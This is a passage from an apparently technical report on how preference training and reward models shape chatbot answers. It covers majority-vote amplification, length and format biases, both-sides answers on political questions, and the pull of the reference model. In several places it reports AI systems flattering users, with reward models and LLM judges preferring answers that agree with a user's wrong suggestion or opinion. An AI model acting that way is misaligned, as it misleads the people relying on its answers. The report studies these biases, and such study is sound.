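Once developers reduce several votes to a majority label, a vote of three to one looks the same as a vote of four to none. Suppose a share p of people prefer A to B. Four randomly chosen people vote on each pair, and developers drop the pairs that split two to two. Among the rest, the odds of a label in A's favor are

[p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p)] / [(1 − p)⁴ + 4(1 − p)³p].

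The logarithm of these odds is the gap that a reward model would learn from the majority labels.

| People who prefer A | Gap from individual votes | Majority labels for A | Gap from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 62% | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 73% | 0.98 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 94% | 2.68 |

Majority voting makes a small lead about 2.4 times as large. An exact split still produces no lead, because A's wins and losses cancel over many pairs.

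The lead may come entirely from form. In the earlier example of two camps, the gap due to length was 0.21 between answers on opposite sides and 0.50 between answers on the same side. With majority labels from four raters, these gaps rise to 0.51 and 1.20, respectively.

The trained reward models show an effect of about this size. Across all the MultiPref test pairs, the average probability for the higher-scoring answer is 0.762 with majority labels and 0.647 with all votes, which correspond to score gaps of roughly 1.2 and 0.6. Training on all votes also makes the reward model's confidence about right, since the answers it favors match 64.8% of individual votes. But this training lowers confidence on agreed and divisive pairs alike, so the reward model still can't distinguish them.

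HelpSteer2's standard release leaves out pairs with high disagreement. A reward model trained on this release is not trained on the conflicting votes that would keep the score gap on divisive pairs near zero. It applies whatever it learned about length or layout from the remaining pairs to the divisive ones.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the size of the gap can identify divisive pairs. If a small gap signaled disagreement, a randomly chosen divisive pair would usually have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. With ordinary reward models, this happens only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

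As an alternative, they trained reward models that give each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s instead of a single score. A rater's view of the gap between A and B then follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B,

where ρ allows for the fact that raters tend to give similar answers similar scores. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits these predicted shares to the raters' actual votes.

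If the gap has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, with 23% of raters significantly preferring A and 23% significantly preferring B. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a gap of zero. Graded votes distinguish them, which Saravanan and colleagues proved is impossible with anonymous two-way choices.

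These models pick the preferred answer as accurately as ordinary reward models. They also rank a divisive pair as more divisive than one that raters agree on 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. A related model, which predicts how many raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, reaches 64.8% on HelpSteer2. An earlier version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which uses only wins and losses, is worse at finding divisive pairs and much worse at picking the preferred answer.

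The improvement shows that at least some divisive pairs differ from agreed ones, because no model could predict disagreement from the text if it came only from the chance selection of raters. But a detector that is right 58% to 65% of the time will miss many divisive pairs.

If training maximizes only the mean, knowing the spread doesn't change the policy that an ordinary reward model would produce. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the spread to remove divisive examples or handle them specially. Developers would still have to decide what the special handling should reward on a contested prompt.

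### Raters also disagree about style

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read samples of divisive pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes. Verbosity was the most common, appearing in 38% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters disagreed over whether a 356-word or a 53-word reply was the better length. Format was a cause in 20% of the MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and ambiguous prompts were a cause in 20% and 22%.

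None of the ten categories covers disagreement over a political or moral position. Disputes about refusals come closest, since they can depend on what raters consider acceptable. Pairs of essays arguing opposite sides of a contested prompt are probably rare in these samples, since the researchers would otherwise have needed a category for them.

If raters also disagree about length, it can't always break the tie when their views on substance cancel out. Suppose 60% of raters value a longer answer at +0.5 and 40% value it at −0.5. Between otherwise equal answers, the longer one wins only 52% of comparisons, and the learned reward gap is about 0.10, a fifth of the size of each rater's own preference.

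Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, separate the taste that raters share from their individual ones. They choose a feature, such as length, and set δ to 1 for answers that have it and 0 for answers that don't. Each rater k has a number θ_k for how much that rater favors the feature. Rater k prefers A to B with probability

σ(r_A − r_B + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B)).

Each rater's θ_k is the average over all raters plus that rater's deviation. A policy can reproduce the average by writing answers with the feature more often, but it can't reproduce the deviations, because its input doesn't identify the rater who will read the answer. Ordinary DPO has no θ_k in its loss, so the policy learns the average.

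Ferrara and colleagues also prove that it's impossible to tell from votes alone whether a shared taste is a bias. Adding any number c to the reward of every answer with the feature and subtracting c from every rater's θ_k leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, even though the first change means that the feature makes answers better and the second means that raters are less biased toward it. The choice of c still affects the policy, because adding c to the reward multiplies the policy's odds of using the feature by exp(c/β). Developers therefore have to decide how often the feature should appear. By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference model's rate.

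In a test with simulated raters, each answer ended with a signature, and the raters tended to favor names that signaled a particular gender and race. The starting policy used the favored and unfavored signatures equally often, and DPO raised the favored one's share to 96%. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. On MultiPref, which has real raters, DPO made answers longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase with no loss in judged quality. So although verbosity divides MultiPref's raters, they still favor longer answers on balance.

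### Keeping the content and changing the form

Longer answers in MultiPref may win because they contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate form from content by comparing two versions of the same answer. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, such as length or a list, then rewrote it again to remove that feature, so that both versions were rewrites. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features. They scored each pair with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference data, and had three people judge it.

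These pairs resemble contested comparisons in that the substance gives little reason to score either version higher. But the questions are mostly uncontroversial. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots.

The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs. The human majority preferred structure about as often, and the reward models disagreed with the majority on only 12.6% of pairs, so they seem to have learned a taste in layout that people share. The high rate doesn't imply a large reward, because even a tiny bonus for lists would make the structured version win every time if nothing else differed. The policy responds to the size of the bonus as well as its direction.

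On length, however, the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in only 33.7%. This casts doubt on the assumption in the example of two camps that all raters value length for its own sake. People may like longer answers when the extra words add information and dislike them otherwise. A reward model that can't reliably distinguish these cases will reward length in general.

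The human majorities on length were often narrow, though. The paper's agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs with a clear majority, compared with 42% of the structure pairs. Three different raters could easily have reversed many of the majorities on length, so some of the conflict between reward models and people on individual pairs must come from disagreement among the people.

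Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The training data accounts for some of this. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, answers with a list beat answers without one 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. When two versions differed mainly in jargon, the human majority chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 47.5%. In natural answers jargon often comes with expertise, so a reward model can learn to score it highly even if readers don't value it.

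The reward models also preferred vague answers, which make many broad claims and develop none of them, about 61% of the time, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that broad claims are hard to prove wrong, so raters seldom penalize them. On a contested prompt, this leniency could favor an answer that mentions many considerations but commits to little.

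That result should be read with caution. The questions were about research on language technology, and the researchers themselves served as the human judges because the subject required expertise. Some of the apparent preference for vagueness may also be a preference for structure, since the vague answer in the paper's printed example is divided into labeled topics, while the specific one is in prose.

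The study's closest equivalent to contested prompts is a set of generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o made one version of each answer more agreeable to the user. People and reward models each preferred the agreeable version about half the time, but often in different pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. Labels from such judges could therefore reward agreement with the user on questions where people show no overall preference for it.

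To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward models further on the modified pairs. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, and the confidence interval easily includes zero.

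For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although that change is also within the margin of error. A rise would make sense because the added feature always appears in the losing answer, so the reward model learns that lists make an answer worse, even though people like them. The tie training that Moya and colleagues propose avoids this problem.

### What persists in newer reward models

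*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model and four newer ones that rank near the top of a standard leaderboard. The questions had checkable answers and covered subjects such as school mathematics and general knowledge. In the length test, each reward model compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length, then with a correct one more than twice as long.

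The older reward model favored the long solutions, but several of the newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to score a shorter wrong answer higher. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected. On a contested prompt, a reward model that penalizes length could favor the shorter of two opposed essays.

All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. So reward models can penalize admissions of uncertainty even if they reward vagueness, because a vague answer can still sound confident. If models hedge more on contested prompts, this general penalty on uncertainty can't be the reason.

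The reward models also favored agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The effect could be stronger on contested prompts, which have no correct answer to offset the suggestion, but the study didn't test that.

Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce in a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged its internal activations for verbose answers and for concise ones, took the difference as a direction for length, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04 among answers to the same prompt. The same method reduced the penalty for uncertainty. It didn't work for agreement with the user, because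 reducing the models' preference for answers that accept wrong suggestions also reduced their preference for answers that accept correct ones.

Suppressing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for each token it wrote. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Expressing uncertainty takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the reward model already gave higher scores to confident-sounding answers.

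## Whether both-sides answers are an artifact or a real compromise

People call a chatbot's answer hedged when it gives both sides, but also when it admits doubt, stays vague or declines to answer. On whether the death penalty is just, the four kinds of answer might look like this:

| Kind of hedging | Example |
|---|---|
| Both-sides answer | "Supporters see it as fair punishment for murder. Opponents point to wrongful convictions." |
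| Epistemic hedging | "I'm not certain, but I think it's unjust." |
| Vagueness | "It raises deep questions about justice, safety and human dignity." |
| Refusal | "I'd rather not discuss this." |

A both-sides answer doesn't have to express doubt. The one in the table plainly states two facts about what people believe, while the answer that does express doubt still takes a side. A reward or penalty for one kind of hedging therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the others. The main evidence on vagueness is still Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models tend to score broad, undeveloped claims higher. There is more evidence on the other three kinds of hedging.

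### Refusing costs votes, and so does giving an opinion

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that distinguish winning answers from losing ones in seven preference datasets, without choosing the features in advance. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers. For each remaining pair, they took the difference between the two answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). They trained a small network to rebuild each difference from about four of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

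| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information on abortion | +11 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
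| Reddit | Is definitive and unqualified | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Says it depends on the individual | +1 (not significant) |

LMArena is the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. In PRISM, people talked about values with 21 language models. HH-RLHF contains judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic collected. A 14-point effect means the answer with the feature wins roughly 43% of otherwise even comparisons, a reward gap of about 0.28. For refusals on LMArena, the gap is about 0.64.

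PRISM's raters marked down both answers that declined to give an opinion and answers that gave a firm one. Both results make sense if people want a neutral answer with content, and the two positive effects fit that reading. But these are correlations across many pairs. The raters who dislike firm opinions may not be the same ones who dislike refusals, and none of the features is exactly a both-sides answer.

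Another problem is that votes can only reveal a preference about something that differs between the two answers in a pair. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers on topics such as abortion and religion often differ in whether the model engages with the question. A both-sides answer could win often in such a dataset by beating refusals, even if no rater compared it with a well-argued answer that takes a side.

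People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. The study showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with a mixture of correct answers, false answers and refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, an unexplained refusal scored about 1.2. Adding a short reason raised the score to 1.9 when 2 of the 18 answers were refusals. When 4 were refusals, it rose only to 1.4, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

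One of the two reasons given for refusing was that the system had found conflicting information, which is close to what a model might say on a contested prompt. This reason worked no better than the other, a lack of relevant information. Refusing some questions also didn't make people trust the system's other answers more. The study left out politics and religion, where people might be more forgiving of refusals, although there is little sign of that in PRISM.

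### Reward models mark down doubt

The HH-RLHF result mixes epistemic hedging with dodging the question. Tests on reward models separate the two better because researchers can add expressions of uncertainty to an answer without changing anything else.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of an answer and added a stated confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models favored the confident copy, even when the answer had lost its original comparison. Training data for reward models rarely includes confidence scores, so the models must have generalized a preference learned from ordinary wording.

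That preference seems to carry over to the trained policy. On a commonsense quiz, preference-trained models mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while their supervised fine-tuned versions gave a wider spread. Leng and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model on extra pairs that favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On school mathematics, a model trained with this reward was 2.7 points more accurate, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

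The direction of the effect on stated confidence isn't entirely settled. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites a 2023 finding that numerical statements of confidence become better calibrated after RLHF. It also describes tests of single phrases, in which reward models gave negative scores to statements with weakening words. Plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones, so these reward models may favor plain assertion more than confidence as such.

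As the previous section showed, newer reward models still penalize doubt. Fein and colleagues corrected for this with the method they had used for length. The models then scored the direct version of an answer higher when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the doubtful version higher when they had ranked them wrongly. So the reward models already contained some information about when doubt was appropriate, but a general penalty on doubtful wording had been masking it.

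Fein and colleagues used questions with right answers, and Leng and colleagues tested reward models on a general benchmark, so neither result is much evidence about contested prompts. Someone may know all the relevant facts about the death penalty and still be unsure whether it is just, and raters might not mind that kind of uncertainty. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on a language model, but in the research on human advisors that Nahar and colleagues review, people don't always think worse of an advisor who expresses uncertainty.

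If the penalty also applies to contested prompts, it favors both-sides answers. "I lean against the death penalty, though I'm unsure" takes a side and uses wording that reward models score lower, while a both-sides answer does neither.

### When a compromise wins the vote

Both-sides answers could also win because they are good compromises. The Borda count, the voting rule that reward learning follows when raters disagree, seems to predict this. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of beating a rival drawn at random from the pool of answers:

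Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′).

The pool includes y itself, and comparing y with itself counts as a tie. According to the theorem, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores if it has unlimited comparisons and can score each answer separately.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any answer's score r(y) makes no difference. The slope of the loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) minus the average of P(y preferred to y′). Setting it to zero gives

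Borda(y) = average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They conclude that reward learning favors widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and they repeat the old criticism that Borda can favor bland options over distinctive ones.

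Yet the theorem doesn't guarantee that a compromise wins. Suppose half the raters rank the three answers pro, balanced, con, the other half rank them con, balanced, pro, and everyone chooses without error. The con camp prefers balanced to pro and the pro camp prefers pro to balanced, so balanced wins 50% of the time. The same is true of every other pair. All three answers therefore have the same Borda score, and the balanced answer earns no more reward than the other two.

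The tie does not depend on how much raters like the balanced answer. Suppose each rater values an answer favoring their own side at 1 and one favoring the other side at 0.3, so a one-sided answer averages 0.65 across the two camps. If everyone values the balanced answer at 0.9, it has the highest average, and if they value it at 0.4, it has the lowest. The votes are identical in both cases because error-free choices reveal only how each rater ranks the answers. This is an instance of the limit that Shirali and colleagues proved for anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons do reveal the order of average values if disagreement follows the same random pattern for every answer. That condition fails on a contested prompt, where people disagree far more about the one-sided answers than about the balanced one.

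Balance gains an advantage once strength of preference affects the choices. Suppose a rater picks the answer they value more with probability σ(5 × difference in value), so close calls often go either way. If balance is worth 0.9, raters choose it over the pro answer with probability σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38 in the pro camp and σ(3) ≈ 0.95 in the con camp. Balance therefore wins about 66.5% of its comparisons with either side, while pro and con still split evenly. The learned reward for balance is about 0.69 higher than for either side.

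The size of that advantage depends on both assumptions. The table shows how often balance beats a one-sided answer when its value or the multiplier changes.

| Value of balance to everyone | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 5 | Multiplier 20 | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 40% | 49% | 50% |

A both-sides answer wins if raters value it above the midpoint between how much they value the other side's answer and their own side's, and loses if they value it below that. Its advantage is largest when raters are moderately decisive, because very careless raters choose almost at random and very decisive ones always pick their own side's answer, however small the difference.

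Some raters may also rank the balanced answer first, which breaks the tie even if nobody makes an error. Suppose a share m of raters like the balanced answer best, a share h like it least, and the rest split evenly between the two camps. The balanced answer then wins (1 + m − h)/2 of its comparisons. If m is 20% and h is 5%, it wins 57.5%.

With a multiplier of 5, a bland, empty answer that both camps value at 0.7 would beat a one-sided answer in 53% of comparisons, but lose to the balanced answer worth 0.9 in 73%. In this example, reward learning favors a bland answer over a one-sided one, but it favors a good balanced answer over both, as long as raters read closely enough to notice the difference.

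Whether balance wins therefore depends on how much people on each side like it, compared with an answer that agrees with them.

### What people on each side think of balanced answers

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured this for 20 divisive issues in American politics, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. They collected ten questions per issue, mostly from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. For each question they generated eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one. For the balanced answer, GPT shortened the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length, then added an opening that acknowledged several perspectives and a closing line about trade-offs.

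The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and read one answer per issue. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings in the PARETO dataset. The table shows average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, for participants on each side of the issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
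| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

On both sides, people approved of the balanced answer less than an answer that took their side, but the drop in approval was under 10%. When the statement was "This AI response is fair", the drop was at most 2%. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

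Stray and colleagues propose that a politically neutral answer is one with "maximum equal approval". This means that no change to the answer could raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and that among the answers that pass this test, it has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. Of the eight kinds of answer, the balanced one came closest to this ideal on 60% of the issues, and the runner-up on 15%.

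There are some large exceptions to these averages. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than their approval of an answer on their side. On moving money from the police to social services, the same gap among liberals was 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

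Most default answers were more popular with liberals, GPT's by the widest margin. Grok's were about equally popular with both sides on average, though which side preferred them varied by issue. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most models' default answers were more popular with conservatives. These defaults come from finished products, so developers' neutrality rules may have shaped them as much as raters' votes did.

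The balanced answer scored only slightly higher than the defaults, averaging 0.685 across the two sides compared with 0.67 for Claude's default answer. It gained approval from conservatives but was no more popular with liberals than most defaults were. A model that already writes somewhat balanced answers may gain little approval by becoming more balanced.

### Why people disliked the balanced answers

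Participants also explained what they liked and disliked. Stray and colleagues counted an answer as disliked if its average rating over the seven statements was 0.25 or less. By this standard, people disliked 4% of balanced answers, 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. A language model then sorted the comments by the complaints they contained.

| Complaint | Disliked default answers | Disliked one-sided answers | Disliked balanced answers |
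|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided or unbalanced | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Oversimplified | 43% | 39% | 45% |
| Unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Generic or canned | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

False balance means treating two positions as equally good when the evidence or the harms favor one of them. Only about 0.4% of ratings of balanced answers (10% of 4%) combined strong dislike with a complaint about false balance. That figure leaves out people with milder objections. Complaints about canned wording were nearly twice as common.

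Raters called nearly half of the disliked balanced answers one-sided, even though the two paragraphs were equally long. They complained about oversimplification just as often. A related pattern is the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

People's reasons for liking an answer suggest that they value balance itself. They praised balanced presentation in 66% of the balanced answers they liked, compared with 29% of the defaults. They praised these answers less often than the defaults for clear and concise wording (72% versus 82%) and for taking a reasoned position (9% versus 20%).

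### From approval ratings to choices

In PARETO, each participant rated one answer to a question without seeing another, whereas raters in preference training choose between two. Someone who would approve of both the balanced answer and the one on their own side might still choose the one on their own side every time. If everyone did that, the result would again be the even split from the error-free example.

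On average, the ratings meet the condition for balance to win. People gave about 0.745 to an answer on their own side, 0.475 to one on the other side and 0.685 to the balanced one, well above the halfway point of 0.61. If these averages could stand in for the values in the earlier example, balance would win about 58% to 63% of comparisons with multipliers between 5 and 20. This estimate is rough because an average rating isn't one person's strength of preference. On abortion, where conservatives lost far more approval, balance might not win.

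A developer who trained on ratings instead of choices would reward balance more reliably. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to ratings by least squares recovers each answer's average value, even if camps disagree. In PARETO, the averages would be 0.685 for the balanced answer and 0.61 for either one-sided answer, regardless of how often raters make errors in close comparisons.

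Length and formatting explain little of PARETO's result. All the answers were short, and the researchers removed formatting such as headings and bold type before showing them. Tone is harder to rule out. For the one-sided answers, the researchers told GPT to state that side's arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters. People who disagreed may have reacted to the blunt wording as well as the position. The study did not include a milder answer that took a side but treated the opposing case fairly, which might have closed some of the gap.

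There is good reason to think that people on both sides of a question like to see it treated fairly. A reward for fair treatment would then reflect a preference they share, so it would not be spurious by the definition used in this report, even if it made answers less distinctive. A both-sides answer is also not an artifact just because it gives no verdict, since many people want to know what each side thinks about a question of values.

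### When the stock form earns the reward

A both-sides answer is an artifact when its stock form earns the reward regardless of its content. The balanced answers in PARETO all used the same template: an opening about different perspectives, two paragraphs of equal length and a closing line about trade-offs. We therefore can't tell from the ratings how much raters approved of the template rather than the arguments.

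A direct test would replace the best arguments for one side with poor ones and keep the length and stock phrases the same. Stray and colleagues expect that people would object to weak arguments for their own side, but they didn't test this. If approval fell among people on that side, they were responding to the content. If a reward model gave both versions the same score, it would be rewarding the form, whether or not the raters had noticed the difference.

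The opposite test would keep the arguments and drop the template. A writer would explain both cases in ordinary prose, without saying that the issue is complex or ending with a call for mutual understanding. If this version scored as well as the standard one, the stock phrases added nothing to the reward, but if it scored much lower, part of the reward came from them. Developers could then use the tie training Moya and colleagues proposed, with pairs that differ only in the template.

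The two sources of reward can easily coexist. Suppose the template adds 0.4 to an answer's score and good arguments for both sides add 0.3. A well-argued both-sides answer then scores 0.7 higher than a one-sided answer, almost the same as the 0.69 that compromise alone produced in the earlier example. Counting its wins over one-sided answers could not distinguish the two explanations.

A reward for good arguments and a reward for the both-sides template would have different effects on other questions. As with the headings earlier, a template bonus of 0.4 at β = 0.1 would multiply the policy's odds of using the template by about 55 wherever no other reward opposes it. The question of whether vaccines cause autism has a correct answer, so presenting two equal sides makes the response worse. A reward for good arguments would not favor the template there, but a reward for the template would,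 unless the reward for accuracy were larger.

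## The pull of the reference model

A chatbot may give both-sides answers simply because it gave them before preference training. A flat reward, which is the same for every answer, leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged. Suppose the reference model gives both sides in 60% of its answers about the death penalty, condemns it in 30% and defends it in 10%. Under a flat reward, the optimal policy does the same, and it also keeps the reference model's usual length, headings and stock phrases.

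### Where the reference model gets its balance

The reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning. A raw pretrained model might continue a question about immigration with a rant or a news story. If the fine-tuning examples are balanced, the model's answers will tend to be balanced too, before raters compare any of them.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked this through training. They took 550 questions on 11 topics from PRISM, had each model answer every question five times, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Refusals and vague answers also counted as neutral.

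The study fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its sampled answers on the topics studied were neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers, and 67% of its sampled answers were supportive. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

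OpenAI had already applied preference training to GPT-3.5 when WildChat's users talked to it, so a model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers can pick up a neutral manner that came from OpenAI's raters or rules.

Preference training then changed the stances much less than supervised fine-tuning had. Bhatia and colleagues call the shifts minimal, but on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, the neutral share fell by 5 to 24 points on abortion, immigration and climate change under all three training methods. So these models got their neutrality from supervised fine-tuning, and preference training slightly reduced it.

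The researchers attribute the small shifts to the data. In UltraFeedback and a second dataset, HH-RLHF, the winning and losing answers mostly take the same stance and differ in wordiness or tone. They then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it, and always rewarded the same side. DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when support was the rewarded side. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method most associated with RLHF, moved support by no more than 2 points whichever side it rewarded. Support moved further when the KL penalty was weaker. An unchanged stance after preference training is therefore weak evidence that the reward favored neither side, because a strong tie to the reference model can keep the stance from moving even when the reward favors one.

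### What an even split does to an existing preference

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used multiple-choice survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans. They made 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B by supervised fine-tuning on different mixtures of those answers. Among the answers that matched one of the parties, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% across the versions.

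The researchers then trained each version again. DPO on an even mixture left every version close to where it had started, but a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought all 11 to equal agreement with the two parties. The results differ because supervised fine-tuning copies the proportions in its data, while DPO adds a reward gap to the preferences already in the model, and that gap is zero when the mixture is even.

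The closed form also shows how uneven the comparisons must be to undo a strong preference. If the reference model favors one answer to a question by 99 to 1, the other answer's reward must be higher by β · ln 99 for the two to become equally likely. At β = 0.1 that difference is 0.46, so the other answer has to win 61% of comparisons, and at β = 0.5 it has to win 91%. In the experiment, the versions with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of opposing examples, and no mixture could restore balance in some training sequences that included another reinforcement learning method.

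These models answered with an option number, so they couldn't give both sides or vary their style. The test therefore isolates stance but leaves out most of what distinguishes real chatbot answers. The result also applies only to splits that are close to even. When the mixture was uneven, all five training sequences made the models more lopsided than their data on topics covered in training.

A reference model can acquire a political lean from data that contains no opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues had politically leaning models answer sets of 5,000 questions from tests of mathematics, general knowledge or commonsense reasoning, then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. In every combination they tried, a smaller model trained on answers from a model that leaned toward one group agreed with that group more than one trained on answers from the model with the opposite lean. So removing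 political questions from the fine-tuning data doesn't guarantee a neutral reference model.

### How a taste for typical text would sharpen the reference

So far the reference model's habits have only survived. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that typicality bias also exaggerates them, because raters find familiar text easier to read and like it better. They measure typicality by the log-probability that a pretrained model gives an answer, and write the reward as

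r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x),

where r_true is the answer's real value and α is the strength of the bias. Put this into the closed form. Since exp((α/β) · log π_ref) is the same as π_ref^(α/β), the reference probability now appears twice, once from the KL penalty and once from the reward:

π∗(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The symbol ∝ leaves out the constant Z(x). If all the answers have equal true value, the last factor is constant and the policy is proportional to the reference model's probabilities raised to the power γ. When α is positive, γ is greater than 1, so the reference model's most probable answers gain probability at the expense of the rest.

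In the death penalty example, let γ be 2, which happens when α equals β. Squaring 60%, 30% and 10% gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing by that total gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The both-sides answer gains 18 points without being any better, and the least common position loses 8 of its 10 points. Sharpening favors whichever answer the reference model gives most often, balanced or not. If the reference model had condemned the death penalty in 60% of its answers and given both sides in 30%, the policy would condemn it in about 78%.

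To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, an earlier Nvidia dataset in which raters score correctness and helpfulness separately. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness score. They measured typicality by the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, a Chinese model, each with a standard error of 0.07.

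An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher helpfulness score. In four other preference datasets, the more typical answer won 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. The comparison in those four datasets did not control for correctness, and GPT-4, rather than people, labeled one of them.

### Why the estimate doesn't fit the formula

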